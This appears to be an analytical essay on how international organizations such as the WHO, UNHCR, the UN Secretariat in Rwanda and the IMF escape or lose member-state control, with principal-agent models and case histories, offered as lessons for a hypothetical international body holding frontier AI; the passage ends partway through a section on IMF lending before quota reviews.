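# Autonomy, mission creep and self-interest in international organizations, and what they suggest about a monopoly AI body

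## How states delegate to international organizations, and how control slips

An international organization is a standing body, with its own staff, that states set up under a treaty or similar agreement. Examples include the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Governments create these bodies to do work they cannot do well alone, and they expect the staff to do it on their behalf, but the staff and their leaders sometimes pursue their own goals instead.

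That possibility matters for the idea that a single international organization should alone develop or hold frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time. No such body exists. If states created one, it might not stay under their control. Its founders would start from the controls that governments already use on ordinary international organizations, which have worked in some cases and failed in others.

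### How members run an organization

Member states set an organization's task and organs in its founding treaty. They usually meet in an assembly, where each has a seat, and leave routine supervision to a smaller governing board. The permanent staff, or secretariat, does the daily work under an executive head, whose title may be director-general or president. Most of the money comes from members, either as assessed contributions, which each must pay under a fixed scale, or as voluntary contributions. A few organizations also have their own revenue from fees, tolls, sales, loans or investments, which does not depend on a yearly vote by members.

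Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, described how states delegated to the WHO and controlled it in the early 2000s. Its 192 members each had one vote in the World Health Assembly, which decided most matters by simple majority and important ones by two thirds. The Assembly elected an Executive Board of 32 technical experts, who sat as individuals rather than as national delegates. The Board nominated the director-general, and the Assembly appointed them. The director-general oversaw nearly 4,000 staff and drafted a two-year budget of more than $2 billion, less than half of it from regular contributions, but could spend nothing until two thirds of the Assembly had agreed. However, the director-general alone decided whether to publish expert reports, and no coalition of states could change their text. A secretariat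 can therefore be tightly controlled in one part of its work and almost free in another.

Political scientists describe this arrangement in terms borrowed from economics. The member states are the principal, which delegates a task, and the organization is the agent, which carries it out. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that is limited in time or scope and that the principal can revoke. Under this definition, the US Congress is a president's principal when it authorizes him to write, for instance, environmental regulations and keeps the power to take that authority back. Its power to remove him by impeachment does not make it his principal.

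*Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Pollack 1999) lists four functions that an agent can perform for states. It can monitor whether they keep their promises and, like a court, fill the gaps that any treaty leaves. It can adopt regulations that are too technical for governments to debate, or that need an author with no reason to favor one country's firms. It can also put proposals to a vote, so that states on the losing side do not reopen every decision with proposals of their own. Most of this work loses its value if the agent simply does what each government tells it, so members cannot remove all of a secretariat's freedom without losing part of what they wanted from it.

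They do keep several tools for limiting it:

- **Appointment.** Members choose the executive head and can refuse a second term.
- **Budget.** They can cut or freeze funds, or tie them to a purpose.
- **Reporting.** They can demand accounts, send in evaluators or set up a standing committee. They can also wait for complaints from people whom the organization has affected, which costs less and catches less.
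- **Veto.** They can require their own approval before the secretariat acts, or overrule it afterwards.
- **Exit.** A member can leave, or threaten to, and take its contributions with it.

These tools interact. After 1960, the countries that received most of the WHO's technical assistance held a two-thirds majority in the Assembly. Together with the director-general, they raised the budget steeply despite resistance from the main donors, who could not win a vote. Cortell and Peterson recount that in 1967 the director-general nevertheless negotiated a ceiling on annual budget growth with key states, because he did not want to risk losing their support.

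### Why control slips

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, which a principal grants on purpose, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once all the controls are in place. A military commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill, and leaves the tactics to him, has given him discretion. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council pressed them constantly for particular results. Hawkins and colleagues call an agent's independent action slack when its principals do not want it. The two main forms of slack are shirking, when the agent puts in less effort than it could on its principals' behalf, and slippage, when it shifts policy towards its own preferences.

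Principal-agent theory attributes slack to ordinary difficulties of supervision. Staff know things that members do not. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, a 1999 article otherwise critical of the theory, Barnett and Finnemore noted that an organization that collects information to make states more transparent to one another gains an informational advantage over all of them. Monitoring takes time and money and, as Pollack pointed out, may still cover only a small part of what an agent does. Members also have to agree on any sanction, so a secretariat that knows where they disagree can keep to actions they will not agree to punish.

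Public choice theory, which applies the economist's assumption of self-interest to politicians and officials, adds a motive to this account of how agents can escape control. William Niskanen argued in 1971 that government bureaus seek larger budgets. The economist Roland Vaubel applied this reasoning to international organizations, arguing that their officials want more money, staff and influence. The approach also treats the state as individuals with their own careers to consider, not as a single actor. *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (2016), a review of mostly empirical research, concluded that scholars who treat states as the prime actors overlook the roles of national politicians, international officials, interest groups and voters.

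Barnett and Finnemore doubted that budgets and turf are officials' only goals, or even their main ones. They pointed to the many NATO and Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe officials who opposed expanding their own organizations in the 1990s. Their alternative starts from Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy. People in modern societies tend to accept an instruction when it follows from a general rule and comes from the proper office, whoever holds that office. They also defer to specialists. International officials have both kinds of authority, and not all of it comes from states. This authority depends on appearing neutral, which is why UN peacekeeping officials worked hard to show that they were only carrying out Security Council resolutions and served no great power.

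On this view, mission creep, the gradual spread of an organization's work beyond its original task, can happen without anyone wanting a bigger organization. When the UN and the European Union began to train police in non-Western countries, their officials believed that Western policing would support democracy. But professional police need courts and prisons, courts need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. Police training grew into a package for remaking a legal system, and each addition seemed reasonable to conscientious experts. Barnett and Finnemore also argued that the rules and specialisms that give a bureaucracy its authority can lead staff to defeat the organization's own goals. They called such behaviour pathology, and the UN's conduct in Rwanda is among the best-known examples.

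One objection to principal-agent theory is that analysts must know beforehand what the agent wants. That is easy with a doctor or a lawyer, who was already practicing before the client hired them. But a secretariat is created by the states that supervise it, and they also write its mission statement, so it is unclear why it would want anything different from what they want. Hawkins and colleagues replied that the framework doesn't assume any particular preferences. Agents could be altruists with limited foresight or selfish maximizers of wealth, and each particular theory has to specify which. The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot, because an analyst who knows only the voting rules and reporting duties can say how far a secretariat could stray but not yet in which direction.

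Cortell and Peterson proposed that professional training and office culture explain what staff want, while the organization's design explains whether they can get it. They expected staff on loan from governments to be less likely to share a common outlook. Their WHO cases are a fair test of the hypothesis that officials care mainly about their budget, and they weaken it without refuting it. In 1970 WHO staff issued guidelines on quality control in drug manufacturing despite American opposition. They then worked for years with colleagues at UNICEF, the UN children's fund, on a code to restrain the marketing of breast-milk substitutes, which the Assembly passed in 1981 over the Reagan administration's objections. The United States paid about a quarter of WHO's budget, so officials who cared mainly about money would have had reason to avoid both disputes. But in 1989, when Washington threatened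 to withhold its contribution if the Palestine Liberation Organization became a member, Director-General Hiroshi Nakajima lobbied the members and brokered a compromise. Concern for the budget explains that episode well, but so does concern for the health work it paid for. The public-choice account can still fit the earlier cases if the staff were seeking influence, but "influence" could explain nearly anything an official might do.

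### Five members on a line

To see the effect of disagreement among principals, suppose five member states must decide how strict an inspection scheme should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each state prefers whichever policy is closer to its own level. The secretariat sets a policy first. The members can then replace it if enough of them prefer the same alternative.

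| Votes needed to overrule | Policies that survive | Result if the secretariat favours 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 to 9 | 8 |
| Four of five | 3 to 7 | 7 |
| Three of five | 5 only | 5 |

Only the voting rule differs between the rows. Under unanimity, the members cannot overturn any policy between 1 and 9, since a move upwards hurts the member at 1 and a move downwards hurts the member at 9. If four votes out of five are enough, they can overturn a policy of 2, because the members at 3, 5, 7 and 9 all gain from a change to 3. They cannot overturn a policy of 3, because the members at 1 and 3 both lose from any increase, which leaves at most three votes for it, and only the member at 1 gains from a decrease. By the same reasoning, the upper limit is 7. Under a simple majority, three members can always move the policy back to 5.

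The secretariat's room to act depends on how far apart the members are as well as on the voting rule. If the five governments had wanted 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, even unanimity would have protected only the policies from 4 to 6. The effort of overruling the secretariat also matters. Suppose that, with the original five, no government will make that effort unless the change brings policy more than one point closer to its own wish. Then a simple majority also leaves everything from 4 to 6 untouched, so the effort of supervision works like a higher voting threshold.

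The harder it is for members to act together, the more freedom their agent has. Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (2001), stated the same rule for legislatures, bureaucracies and courts in general, and used it to explain how the power of the European Court of Justice changed. In their account, from 1958 to 1987 national vetoes nearly halted lawmaking in the Council, where the member governments vote. Governments that disliked a Court ruling could in practice answer it only by revising the treaty, and the Court did more than any other body to advance integration. After 1987 the Council could pass many laws with roughly five sevenths of its weighted votes. Governments could now rewrite ordinary legislation, so the Court had less freedom in interpreting it. The Court kept its freedom in interpreting the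 treaties, because changing them still required every member's agreement. Pollack called treaty revision the "nuclear option" because it is highly effective but so hard to use that members will reserve it for flagrant cases.

A demanding voting threshold gives a secretariat more freedom only when it can act first and members must gather the votes to stop it. If the secretariat needs permission beforehand, the same threshold restricts it. Suppose the policy in force is 4 and the secretariat, which still favours 8, can only make proposals. Under unanimity, the members at 1 and 3 will block any increase. Under simple majority, if members must accept or reject the proposal as it stands, the secretariat can win the votes at 5, 7 and 9 for a policy just short of 6. Cortell and Peterson accordingly expected staff to be most independent where they have wide discretion and voting power is widely dispersed,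 and least independent where voting power is just as dispersed but staff need approval for each step. Tsebelis and Garrett observed that, before 1987, the unanimity rule would have protected the European Commission, the EU's executive, from being overruled when it carried out laws, but also meant that there were few laws to carry out.

Studies of many organizations at once are rarer than case studies. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) compared sixteen UN institutions and found two combinations of features that went together with slack. Both included staffing rules that favoured the secretariat, which came close to being a necessary condition. One combined these rules with wide access for third parties, the other with extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. Because slack is hard to observe, Heldt and colleagues inferred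 it from whether members responded by bringing in an outside evaluator, creating an oversight committee, cutting the budget or cutting staff. They acknowledged that members also cut budgets for other reasons and that some slack goes unpunished. The second problem is more serious here, because a secretariat would look obedient in their data if its members were too deadlocked to punish it, and the five-member example predicts that a secretariat has the most freedom in that case.

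States can also lose control of an organization while it is still being designed. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, reported that officials of existing organizations now regularly help to design new ones, and that the resulting organizations are less likely to contain vetoes and other formal means of state control. Her examples include the World Food Programme and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), officials influence the design even when they openly oppose what states want. Governments have looked for ways to recover control, and Johnson saw the growing use of earmarked funds, voluntary contributions that the recipient may spend only on what the donor specifies, as one of them.

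### Autonomy, drift and capture

Complaints about international organizations tend to contradict one another. Some critics, as Hawkins and colleagues put it, see Frankenstein's monsters that have escaped their makers, while others see tools that powerful states secretly control. An organization can have either problem without the other.

Autonomy is a secretariat's ability to form its own aims and act on them, and it may serve the organization's purpose or harm it. The WHO did not issue travel warnings until the SARS epidemic of 2003, when its medical staff began to do so on their own initiative. Cortell and Peterson class this as independent action by the staff. It was also a reasonable way to protect public health, which is the WHO's purpose. Johnson welcomes such independence as a check on governments. She argues that states often cannot agree on what they want and that they look after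 people within their own borders, whereas international officials tend to care about a policy field as a whole. Her case is strongest where the staff's professional aims match the mandate and member states can still reverse a mistake.

Drift occurs when the staff or the executive head use their autonomy to move an organization towards what they prefer and away from its mandate and what its members collectively want. Capture occurs when one or a few members turn the organization to their own ends, which can happen even if the staff are entirely obedient. The remedies conflict, because concentrating control in a handful of governments makes it easier to overrule a wayward secretariat but also reduces the number of governments that must agree before they can use the organization for themselves. Some failures are neither drift nor capture. Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international cooperation,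 remarked to Barnett and Finnemore that organizations often adopt policies out of weakness, because they have no autonomy. When states cannot agree or will not pay, officials may have only bad options.

In practice, the labels depend on whose wishes are used as the standard. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, admitted Palestine as a full member. Heldt and colleagues cite this as a case of slippage, because the US government held that the secretariat had moved policy away from the preferences of its main principal. The United States stopped paying its dues and later left. But Russia and the African and Arab members had supported the admission, and an objection from one member, even the largest contributor, does not show that the staff defied the members as a whole.

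## The UN refugee agency and the UN Secretariat in Rwanda: when rules defeat the mission

An organization can undermine its own mission even when its staff are not acting out of self-interest. Barnett and Finnemore define dysfunction as any behavior that undermines an organization's publicly stated mission. They classify the possible causes as internal or external to the organization, and as material or cultural.

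| | Material causes | Cultural causes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the organization | Departments compete for turf, budgets and staff | Rules, routines and professional habits crowd out the goal |
| Outside the organization | Member states disagree, or do not want the mandate fulfilled | Staff follow what the wider world considers legitimate, whether or not it works |

Pathology belongs in the top right cell. The main rival explanation, the weakness Keohane pointed to, belongs in the bottom left. The UN refugee agency and the UN Secretariat in New York are good cases for comparing the two, because researchers have studied the archives of both and can show what officials knew when they made their decisions.

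### Five mechanisms

Barnett and Finnemore describe five ways bureaucratic culture can produce pathology. In one, procedures become ends in themselves because staff fit the mission to familiar rules instead of writing rules to suit the mission. The UN, for example, came to treat elections as the sign that a reconstruction mission had succeeded, and its officials held them in places where they often admitted a vote was premature. In Bosnia, the results ratified the ethnic cleansing that the UN and outside powers had intervened to prevent.

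Bureaucracies also make general rules that deliberately ignore local detail, and their staff tend to assume that what worked in one country will work in the next. Yasushi Akashi, a UN envoy, had some success in Cambodia by avoiding force and staying impartial, and he took the same approach in Bosnia. His critics argue that this stopped him from using force to defend the UN's "safe havens" when force would probably have worked.

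The idea of normalized deviance comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger disaster. Staff make a small exception to a safety rule after weighing the risk, then repeat it until it becomes routine. After enough turnover, staff may not know that anyone once thought the exception dangerous. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of this process in an international organization, and they offered the refugee agency only as an example that came to mind.

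Insulation means that staff do not receive, or do not use, information about how their work is going. It is more likely when staff share the same professional training and when success is hard to measure. James Ferguson found that a World Bank report on Lesotho described a country that historians and geographers would hardly have recognized, with exactly the problems the Bank knew how to solve.

Finally, the divisions of an organization can develop cultures that clash. In Bosnia, UN relief agencies wanted to help whoever was in need, while other officials believed the UN's authority depended on not taking sides. The resulting policies contradicted one another and left civilians without adequate protection.

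Rigid procedures, universal formulas and normalized deviance follow from what a bureaucracy is, so Barnett and Finnemore expect to find a little of each in any organization. A vague mission, weak feedback and strong professionalism make these problems worse, and can also create insulation and clashing cultures. They call the link between all this and actual harm "probabilistic, not deterministic". That is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a bureaucracy that behaves well does not count against it. Weak feedback is also both a cause of insulation and a large part of what insulation means, so finding the two together proves little. The theory is more useful for suggesting where to look in a particular case than for predicting how often organizations will fail.

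### The refugee agency and "voluntary" return

The UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) protects refugees and seeks a lasting end to their exile by helping them return home, settle in the country that took them in, or move to a third country. International law forbids states from sending refugees back to a place where they would face persecution, a rule known as non-refoulement. In Barnett and Finnemore's account, UNHCR before 1980 treated return as one of three solutions and insisted that it be safe and voluntary. Over the following years, the agency relaxed these conditions one exception at a time, and involuntary returns became more common.

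Official wording did change in this direction. In 1980 UNHCR's Executive Committee held that the voluntary character of return "should always be respected", a phrase quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Ensuring That Repatriation Is Voluntary*. *Back to where you once belonged* (Long 2013), a review that UNHCR commissioned, traces the later changes. In 1983 the committee called voluntary return the most desirable solution where appropriate and feasible. By 1996 it was "the most preferred solution", and in 2004 the committee agreed that return need not always wait for a political settlement in the refugees' own country. However, the Executive Committee is made up of governments, not UNHCR staff, so these texts reflect what states wanted at least as much as bureaucratic habits.

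The earlier strictness had suited states too. The UN General Assembly adopted the rule against forced return in 1946, when Western governments did not want to send people back to the Soviet bloc. UNHCR's predecessor resettled about a million refugees and helped only 73,000 to go home. Long also corrected the common belief that few refugees returned before 1980. More than a million African refugees went home between 1970 and 1980, mostly on their own initiative after a war or colonial rule had ended. UNHCR helped with the logistics and had little reason to ask whether they were willing. Their willingness became an important question in the 1980s, when UNHCR began to initiate returns as well as assist them.

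The voluntary principle had already done little to protect the Rohingya, a Muslim minority from Myanmar. Jeff Crisp, who had commissioned Long's review for UNHCR, used the agency's archives to tell their story in *'Primitive people'*, published by the Humanitarian Practice Network. About 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh to escape a military assault in 1978, and almost all of them had returned by the end of 1979. The Bangladeshi government withheld food to make them leave. UNHCR later acknowledged up to 10,000 deaths in the camps and publicly blamed epidemics, while its field staff privately blamed the government for not distributing available food. One senior official said the agency did not ask refugees whether they wanted to go, and sent them back if they did not object. Two field staff who tried to raise the alarm lost their places in the operation.

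About 250,000 Rohingya fled again in 1991 and 1992. This time UNHCR resisted at first, and in December 1992, as evidence grew that refugees were being harassed in the camps, it dissociated itself from the returns. It then rejoined the operation because staff doubted that they could stop the authorities from pressuring refugees. In May 1993 it signed an agreement to help refugees who chose to leave and to run "promotional activities" to motivate refugees to return. In July 1994 a senior official from headquarters announced that Myanmar was now safe and that the agency would actively encourage return. Staff would hold a mass registration instead of checking each person's wishes, and anyone who wanted to stay had to decline to register, which few felt able to do. By mid-1995, 200,000 had gone back.

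UNHCR's own evaluators concluded that the refugees feared returning and believed they had no choice. Human Rights Watch's *The Rohingya Muslims* (1996) reports that the agency publicly presented the operation as a success that vindicated its shift from relief to promoting repatriation. Dock (2020) judged both the 1970s and the 1990s returns premature and unsafe.

This history supports a slightly different version of Barnett and Finnemore's theory. The conduct of 1978 came before the supposed loosening, so practice did not start out strict and then loosen steadily. Staff also remembered the danger, and in 1992 one of them warned that the government was close to repeating the deaths of 1978. The retreat between December 1992 and July 1994 resembles normalized deviance, but it took less than two years and many of the people involved objected.

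Clashing cultures are easier to see. Barnett and Finnemore describe UNHCR protection officers who thought of themselves as the refugees' lawyers, and regional bureaus that would accept a risky return if it satisfied member states or helped a peace agreement. In Bangladesh, Crisp found managers who felt trapped between a headquarters that wanted returns and field staff who disputed them. Feedback was also weak, because officials could easily count how many people had crossed the border but not how many had wanted to. A senior official said in 1993 that the Rohingya were "primitive people" who would go where they were told, which suggests that some of the agency's staff did not think they needed the refugees' opinion.

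Rwandan refugees returned in large numbers from Zaire and Tanzania in the mid-1990s. Long quotes Barnett's 2000 verdict that in these operations, as in the Rohingya returns, voluntariness "was pushed to its absolute limits, possibly beyond recognition". Since the theory is also Barnett's, the verdict illustrates it more than it tests it.

Another 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017. Donor governments again wanted them to return quickly, and UNHCR signed a repatriation agreement with Myanmar. Crisp saw two obstacles to a repeat of the 1990s. The world's press was watching much more closely, and the refugees were clearer about their terms for returning. In a 2018 survey, 99 percent said they would go back only if certain conditions were met, and most mentioned citizenship. Both gave the agency outside feedback, which had been scarce in 1978.

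### The cable of January 1994

The fullest account of the UN's conduct in Rwanda comes from an independent UN inquiry that reported in December 1999. Its three members had unrestricted access to the organization's files and staff. Kofi Annan, who was Secretary-General by then, appointed them even though they would be examining his own conduct as head of the peacekeeping department in 1994, and their report criticized him.

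In August 1993 Rwanda's government and the Rwandese Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel movement, signed a peace agreement that called for an international force. A UN reconnaissance mission estimated that the task needed 4,500 troops. The Secretariat did not believe the Security Council would agree to so many, so it asked for 2,548. In October the Council created the force, known as UNAMIR, but rejected a proposal for UNAMIR to help recover illegal weapons. UNAMIR was only to contribute to security in the capital, Kigali, within a weapons-free area that the two parties would set up themselves.

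On 11 January 1994 UNAMIR's Canadian commander, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a militia linked to the president's party. The man had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 of them in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, and he offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, although he admitted the offer might be a trap.

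Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza, signed the replies, which went out in Annan's name. They forbade the raid, saying it exceeded UNAMIR's mandate. Dallaire and the UN's political representative, Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, were instead to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, on the assumption that he knew nothing about it, and to inform the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. The "overriding consideration" was to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force. Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. The head of his party reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster. In February, UNAMIR again asked for permission to act against arms caches, and UN headquarters answered that the Rwandan authorities were responsible for public security.

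These answers followed the traditional rules of peacekeeping, under which the parties consent, the UN stays neutral, and its troops use force only to defend themselves. In November, Dallaire had sent New York draft rules of engagement that also allowed force to stop executions and attacks on refugees. Headquarters never formally replied. Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, told the inquiry that headquarters had no procedure at the time for formally approving such drafts. The killing of Pakistani and American peacekeepers in Somalia in 1993 had also made the Secretariat much more cautious.

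On 6 April Habyarimana's plane was shot down, and the killing of Tutsi and of opposition politicians began within hours. About 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers and Belgium withdrew its troops, much as the informant had said the militia wanted. On 21 April the Council cut UNAMIR to about 270. It reversed that decision in May and authorized 5,500 troops, but only 550 were in place by late July.

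The inquiry identified a lack of resources and of political will as the overriding failure, and divided responsibility among the Secretary-General, the Secretariat, the Council, UNAMIR and the wider membership. It saw no reason to criticize New York's reading of the mandate, but it faulted Annan and Riza for not briefing the then Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, about the cable. It also objected that nobody informed the Council, even in February, when it was clear that Habyarimana had done nothing. It criticized officials for treating the massacres as a breakdown of the cease-fire between two armies and spending weeks trying to restore that cease-fire, a mistake the Council's members also made.

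Several of the five mechanisms are visible here. Officials protected the UN's neutrality after it had stopped serving any purpose, and they applied a formula for wars between two sides to a campaign of extermination. Departments also failed to share information. In August 1993 the UN published a report by a human rights investigator, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, that raised the possibility of genocide in Rwanda, but the team planning UNAMIR that month apparently did not know it existed. Dallaire told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered the size of the force if he had read the report.

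### Did officials have a better choice?

The case for blaming states is strong in Rwanda. Before UNAMIR existed, American diplomats suggested a symbolic presence of 100 soldiers, and France thought 1,000 would be enough. After losing soldiers, Belgium lobbied to withdraw the whole force. The peacekeeping department searched for troops for over a month with little success, yet thousands became available in June for an operation under French command. Ingvar Carlsson, the former Swedish prime minister who chaired the inquiry, told the Security Council that it could have prevented at least some of the tragedy, according to a United Nations press release (2000).

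A cable sent on 9 April also suggests that officials were not simply devoted to their rules. In it, UN headquarters told Dallaire to stay impartial and within his mandate, but gave him discretion to go further if this was essential for evacuating foreign nationals, who included citizens of powerful governments.

A fair test is to look for decisions that officials could have taken without any state's permission. Telling the Council about the January cable would have required no troops, money or new mandate. Salomons (2022), in *On the Agency and Pathology of International Organizations*, points out that Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring any threat to peace before the Council. Boutros-Ghali said he did not see the cable until later, so he could hardly have used this power over it. Telling the Council was still the better option, and the Secretariat did not take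 it, but it is much less certain that doing so would have saved lives. France and the United States, two permanent members of the Council, already knew of the warning through their ambassadors, and the Council reduced the force in April when everyone knew about the killings.

The evidence on UNHCR is also mixed. Bangladesh had little land or money to spare and, as Faulkner and Schiffer argue, its own interest in keeping refugee numbers down. Without UNHCR, the refugees might have had no protection at all. These circumstances explain why the returns went ahead and why the agency stayed. They explain less well why UNHCR used a mass registration that refugees had to opt out of, over the objections of its own staff, and then advertised the result.

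The two explanations overlap. The Secretariat cut its request for troops before the Council saw it, and the inquiry thought the Secretariat had probably judged the Council's mood correctly. Officials had learned caution from governments and then applied it without waiting for instructions. Barnett and Finnemore allow that pressure from states can create an organization's culture as well as override it. Two cases that became well known because they went badly are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes or how likely such harm is. Estimating that likelihood would require looking at organizations with equally vague missions and weak feedback that did no comparable harm.

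Neither explanation requires greedy officials. A bureau that wanted the largest possible budget would have asked for 4,500 troops in Rwanda, and a refugee agency with the same aim would have had reason to keep its camps full. Long observes that UNHCR had its own interest in returns, which offered a visible way out of difficult operations, but this was an interest in finishing a job rather than growing. A monopoly AI body with modest funds and conscientious staff could fail in the same way. Tightening the budget, a standard remedy for a self-serving agent, would not necessarily help. In Rwanda, the Council's constant demands for savings weakened a mission that was already too weak. UNAMIR asked for 22 armored personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy.

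## The International Monetary Fund: what exclusive knowledge buys

In January 1994 the UN Secretariat had a warning that it did not pass on to the Security Council. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund) has a constant information advantage, because gathering and interpreting economic data is a large part of its work. Governments founded it at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. It is best known for lending to countries that are running short of foreign currency, which accept policy conditions in return. Each member contributes a sum called its quota, which largely determines its votes and how much it can borrow. The members choose an Executive Board of about two dozen directors, which approves each loan. The staff work under a managing director.

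### From confidential data to a finished program

When a government asks for a loan, IMF economists visit its capital and see information it does not publish, such as how much of the central bank's foreign currency is already pledged and which banks are close to failing. Other member governments learn most of this from the staff's report, if at all.

The economists then turn the figures into limits, using a method called financial programming. In the combined accounts of a country's banks, the money that the public holds equals the banks' net foreign assets plus their net domestic credit. So, from one year to the next:

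change in foreign assets = change in money − change in domestic credit

Suppose IMF staff expect the public to hold 10 billion more in money next year and want the country's foreign assets to rise by 4 billion. Domestic credit, including lending to the government, can then grow by 6 billion. If the staff expect the public to hold only 7 billion more, the limit drops to 3 billion. The equation is undisputed bookkeeping, but the lower forecast halves the new credit allowed. A finance ministry that cannot produce its own forecast has no way to test the staff's forecast when it negotiates the limit.

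The government formally proposes the program in a letter of intent, though IMF staff often help to write it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) describes how management and the Board divide the decisions that follow. Management alone sets "prior actions", which a government must take before the Board approves a loan or completes a later review. Until 2000, Board papers did not always describe the government's progress on them. The Board approves the other conditions, and only it can waive a stricter one that a borrower misses. But when a borrower misses one of the looser "benchmarks", management can delay the review that releases the next instalment, or refuse to submit it. A director can still call a meeting, though management may then withhold its recommendation.

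The directors therefore receive a complete package that the borrower has already accepted. They would have to reopen the negotiation to change one condition, while the country runs out of currency, and they very rarely reject a program. This puts the staff in nearly the same position as the secretariat in the earlier five-member example, which could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. However, a low rejection rate does not prove that the Board is weak. Management sounds out the larger members beforehand and has no reason to submit a program they would refuse, so a powerful Board could also have a low rejection rate.

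### Who can check the work

The staff's advantage is greatest over governments with small finance ministries. Such a ministry may have only a few economists who can examine the Fund's forecast, and they also have a crisis to manage. Small countries often share a director on the Board with many others. The United States has its own director, as well as economists at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve who can redo the Fund's calculations.

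In October 2026 the IMF called on Washington to reduce its spending. A counselor to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that people should remember "how messy their forecasts have been in the past", according to International Business Times' *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back* (2026). The IMF staff's report on the American economy that year had described the US fiscal path as "a growing global stability risk". The Atlantic Council's *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* quotes that report and argues that the Fund's larger members have not heeded its advice enough.

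Expertise explains only part of the difference, because the United States does not need to borrow from the Fund. A country with excellent economists but no reserves would still have to accept the Fund's loan conditions. The comparison shows that the Fund has more influence over small borrowers, but it cannot separate the effects of knowledge and money.

Knowledge also gives the staff more control over what a program contains than over what happens afterwards. In a sample of programs from 1999 to 2003, the Independent Evaluation Office found that, excluding prior actions, governments met 54 percent of structural conditions on time. These conditions demand particular reforms rather than numerical targets. Reform continued at almost the same rate whether or not governments had met the conditions. Compliance was lower in programs that covered more sectors, possibly because these overstretched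 the ministries coordinating them. Governments also know things the staff don't, such as which laws their parliaments will pass.

### How loan conditions spread

For its first four decades the Fund asked mainly for smaller budget deficits, tighter money and currency devaluation. It could tell a government to reduce its deficit, but the government chose whether to raise taxes or cut spending. In the 1980s the Fund began to choose the means as well, with conditions on trade, state-owned companies, tax systems and, later, labor markets and social policy.

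The fullest count of IMF loan conditions is in *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016), which lists 55,465 conditions for 131 countries, drawn from 4,590 loan documents. Structural conditions rose from very low levels in the mid-1980s to a peak average of about 16 per country per year in 1998–99. The median country with a program had about 42 conditions of all kinds a year between 1996 and 2007. Because selling a national company and publishing a budget each count as one condition, these figures measure how widely the Fund intervened better than how deeply.

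The Independent Evaluation Office tried to measure the depth of the Fund's structural conditions, meaning how much lasting change they would bring. Using the Fund's database, it counted 7,139 such conditions in 216 programs approved from 1995 to 2004, an average of 17 per program year. About a third fell outside the Fund's core fields. The office examined 1,306 of the conditions more closely and judged that fewer than 5 percent would have brought lasting change by themselves, while 43 percent would have changed little or nothing. Many of the latter required only a plan or a draft law.

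The Fund tried to reduce the number of conditions. In 2000 the managing director told staff to use only conditions that mattered for the wider economy, and in 2002 the Board adopted guidelines that called for "parsimony" and required each condition to be critical to the program's goals. The share of conditions on trade and privatization fell, but the total number did not. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office later gave examples of conditions in loans approved in 2004 and 2005. One specified which medical experts could certify a disability, and another called for specific amendments to a Law of Misdemeanors. The office proposed a flexible cap of four or five conditions a year.

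Whether the Fund has since become more restrained depends on the measure. In a 2018 update, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found a third fewer structural conditions per completed review in 2010–17 than in 2003–07. Kentikelenis and colleagues counted conditions per country per year, and found that the average fell sharply in 2008 but had returned to its 2001–07 level of 12.1 by 2014. They accuse the Fund of "escalating commitment to hypocrisy", meaning that it answered criticism with new slogans and token reforms. The numbers support the charge that practice lagged behind the promises, but cannot show that officials meant to deceive anyone.

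Self-interest is a possible motive for adding conditions, since more conditions give staff more to negotiate and monitor. But conditions also multiplied because outsiders found them useful. Aid donors used them to monitor their own support programs, and others used them to track countries' progress towards joining the European Union. Departments within the Fund could each press for the reforms they cared about without bearing the consequences of an overloaded program. Kentikelenis and colleagues trace the original expansion to the United States, the Fund's largest member, which pushed in the mid-1980s for programs that would restructure economies, so what critics later called mission creep began partly at a member's request.

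### Lending before quota reviews

The public-choice economist Roland Vaubel looked for a more direct sign of self-interest. The Fund must review its quotas at least every five years. Officials who want more resources have a reason to lend freely before a review, so that the remaining funds look inadequate and members agree to an increase. In studies from the 1990s, Vaubel reported that lending tended to rise before reviews, a pattern he called "hurry-up lending".

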